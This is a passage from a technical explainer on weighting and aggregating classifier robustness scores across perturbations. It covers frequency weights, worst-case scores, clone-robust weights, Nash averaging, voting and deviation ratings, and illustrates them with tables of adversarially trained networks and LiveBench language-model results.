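where w_φ is the share of perturbed items that have perturbation φ. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness uses the same idea, with accuracy in place of the ratio.

Biologists use an almost identical formula. In 2007, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed measuring the robustness of a living system as

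R = ∫ ψ(p) D(p) dp

over all perturbations p, where ψ(p) is the probability of the perturbation and D(p) is how well the system performs its function under it. Česka, Šafránek and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems*, describe this as a weighted average over the space of perturbations. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* calls the definition general enough for a wide range of problems. If D(p) is accuracy under the perturbation divided by clean accuracy, and there is a finite list of perturbations, Kitano's formula becomes the weighted mean above.

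Kitano's version also sets D(p) to zero whenever performance falls below a cut-off. This suits an organism that dies below a certain level of energy, but it can exaggerate small differences between classifiers. With a cut-off of 0.70, the standard network would keep its colour score of 0.72, while the FGSM-trained network's 0.69 would become zero. Their means over the ten corruptions would be 0.85 and 0.78.

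Weighting perturbations by their frequency can separate two networks that tie on the plain mean. Suppose 60% of one camera's bad images are noisy, 20% are blurred and 20% have low contrast. The FGSM-trained network's weighted score is then 0.88, and the standard network's is 0.82. Another camera's bad images might be 40% too bright or dark, 40% low in contrast, 10% noisy and 10% blurred. For that camera, the standard network scores 0.88 and the FGSM-trained network scores 0.84. The weighted scores are still ratios, so either camera's owner would also need the networks' clean accuracies.

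The share of clean images matters as well. If w is the share of all images that are perturbed, overall accuracy is

A_clean × (1 − w + w R_w)

Suppose one network has a clean accuracy of 83% and a weighted score of 0.85, and a second has 80% and 0.95. When 10% of images are perturbed, the first is right on 81.8% of all images and the second on 79.6%. The second network is more accurate overall only when more than about 36% of images are perturbed.

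The main argument against frequency weights is that rare disasters hardly affect the result, which is why Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their average. That may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a car that fails on the 1% of images taken facing a low sun. Frequencies are also often unknown, and they change when a camera moves from Spain to Norway. Past frequencies are of little use against an attacker, because a successful attack will become more common.

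The lowest score gives a guarantee even when the frequencies are unknown. A weighted mean can't be lower than the lowest score in it, so the standard network keeps at least 72% of its clean accuracy on any mixture of the ten corruptions, provided the images, the strengths and the number of corruptions per image match the test. Robust accuracy gives a stronger guarantee, which holds even if someone picks the worst perturbation separately for each image. However, choosing by either measure can select a network because it does slightly better in a case that never arises. For the first camera above, which has no colour problems, choosing by the lowest score would select the network that keeps less of its accuracy.

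### Grouping duplicates

A tester who doesn't know how often each perturbation occurs may still want to keep noise from getting triple weight just because the benchmark includes three types of it. The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each family, then average the family scores. In the recounted table, this restores the tie at 8.49. The tester can keep all three types of noise in the benchmark, but has to decide which perturbations belong to each family.

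That decision can matter as much as the original one. Suppose a tester sorts the ten corruptions of 2019 into five families: noise and interference; blur; obstruction; brightness, contrast and colour; and translation, rotation and flips. The standard network then averages 0.85 and the FGSM-trained one 0.87. Laugros and colleagues found no overlap between corruptions that this grouping puts together, such as contrast and brightness, even though the families look sensible.

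*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) accounts for degrees of similarity between tasks instead of sorting them into fixed families. The method places each task at a point in space, with similar tasks close together, and draws a ball of radius r around it. Where balls overlap, the method splits the volume equally among their tasks. A task's weight is its share of the total volume the balls cover.

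For example, if two noises are at 0 and 0.2 on a line, fog is at 10, and each perturbation covers the interval within 1 of its position, the noises' intervals overlap over a length of 1.8. The noises split this overlap equally and each also has 0.2 to itself, so each gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, while fog gets 2. Dividing by the total of 4.2 gives weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. If the noises were identical, the weights would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and if they were more than 2 apart, all three weights would be equal. A small change in how similar two perturbations are therefore changes their weights only slightly.

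Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the user to choose the distances and the radius, which is difficult. One minus the overlapping score is a candidate for the distance between corruptions, but it may violate the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. If A overlaps B by 0.9 and B overlaps C by 0.9, while A overlaps C by only 0.5, then going from A to C through B is shorter (0.2) than going directly (0.5). The radius also matters a great deal, because the weights are nearly equal when it is very small or very large. With many tasks, an exact calculation is probably impractical, but random sampling gives a good approximation.

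### Letting a game set the weights

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed **Nash averaging** in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* as a way to ignore duplicates without first identifying them. One imaginary player chooses a mixture of models to maximize the score, and an opponent chooses a mixture of tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its mixture alone. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. A model's rating is its average score across tasks, weighted by the opponent's mixture.

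Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the effect of copies with three programs whose results against each other follow a rock-paper-scissors pattern. A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A, so all three have the same average. If a copy of C is added, B has the highest ordinary average because it nearly always beats two opponents, and A has the lowest because it nearly always loses to two. Nash averaging splits C's weight of one third equally between C and its copy, and all the ratings stay equal.

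Nash averaging gives all the weight to colour changes when applied to the five networks in the 2019 table. Colour is the standard network's worst corruption, and the standard network has the best colour score of the five, so neither player can gain by switching. Adding more noises or blurs does not change the result, as intended, but the scores for the other nine corruptions also have no effect. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that Nash averaging may use only a few tasks to evaluate models when results for many are available.

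They also object that the ratings can depend heavily on which models take part. The 2019 study provides a striking example if the fully augmented network joins the other five. Its lowest score is 0.92, for vertical flips, and no other network comes close to that. All the weight therefore moves from colour to flips:

| Network | Rating among the original five | Rating after the sixth joins |
|---|---|---|
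| Fully augmented | | 0.92 |
| Standard | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FGSM | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| FGSM-LL | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| PGD | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| PGD-LL | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The PGD-LL network moved from last place to a tie for second, although nobody retrained or retested it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on the models supplied and that the method takes control away from the user. They also show that a tiny change in the data can change the equilibrium abruptly. This is a problem for near-duplicate perturbations because the guarantee covers only exact copies, and two different noises never give exactly the same scores.

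Lanctot and colleagues prefer to rank the models on each task and combine the rankings with a voting rule, so the tasks can use different scales. In the 2019 table, the standard network beats the FGSM-trained one on six corruptions, loses on three and ties on one. Excluding ties, the standard network also beats each of the other three adversarially trained networks on most corruptions, although the PGD-trained network has the highest sum.

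Voting ignores the size of each difference, so the standard network's lead of 0.02 on obstructions counts as much as its deficit of 0.13 on blur. Some voting rules protect against copies of models, but not against copies of tasks. For example, with three noises scored alike and four blurs scored alike, as before, the FGSM-trained network would win the vote by eight to six.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the protection against copied tasks but changes the aim of the player who chooses tasks. Two other players choose models and compete for the higher score on the same task, while the third chooses tasks on which the two models' scores differ most. The third player therefore gains nothing by choosing a task that every model fails, whereas Nash averaging would put all the weight on that task.

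The solution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed choice instead. A model's rating is the average change in payoff from committing to that model, so it is zero at best. There can be many such plans, so the method minimizes the largest of these changes, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats the step for the rest. The ratings are unique, and copying a model or a task does not change them.

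Marris and colleagues applied the method to 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each with strengths on different tasks. Marris and colleagues consider the tie appropriate because ranking specialists requires a further assumption about which tasks matter. A buyer choosing one model must still make that assumption. The weights also depend on which models are compared, as in Nash averaging.

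Choosing to ignore duplicate perturbations is a decision about how much each one matters. Lanctot and colleagues point out that if repeating a task never changes the result, a tester can't use repetition to give it more weight, and they leave the weights to the evaluator. If the tester knows how often each perturbation occurs, a weighted mean needs no special treatment for duplicates. For example, if blur affects 40% of a camera's bad images and the tester lists it twice by mistake, splitting the 40% between the two entries leaves the combined score unchanged.
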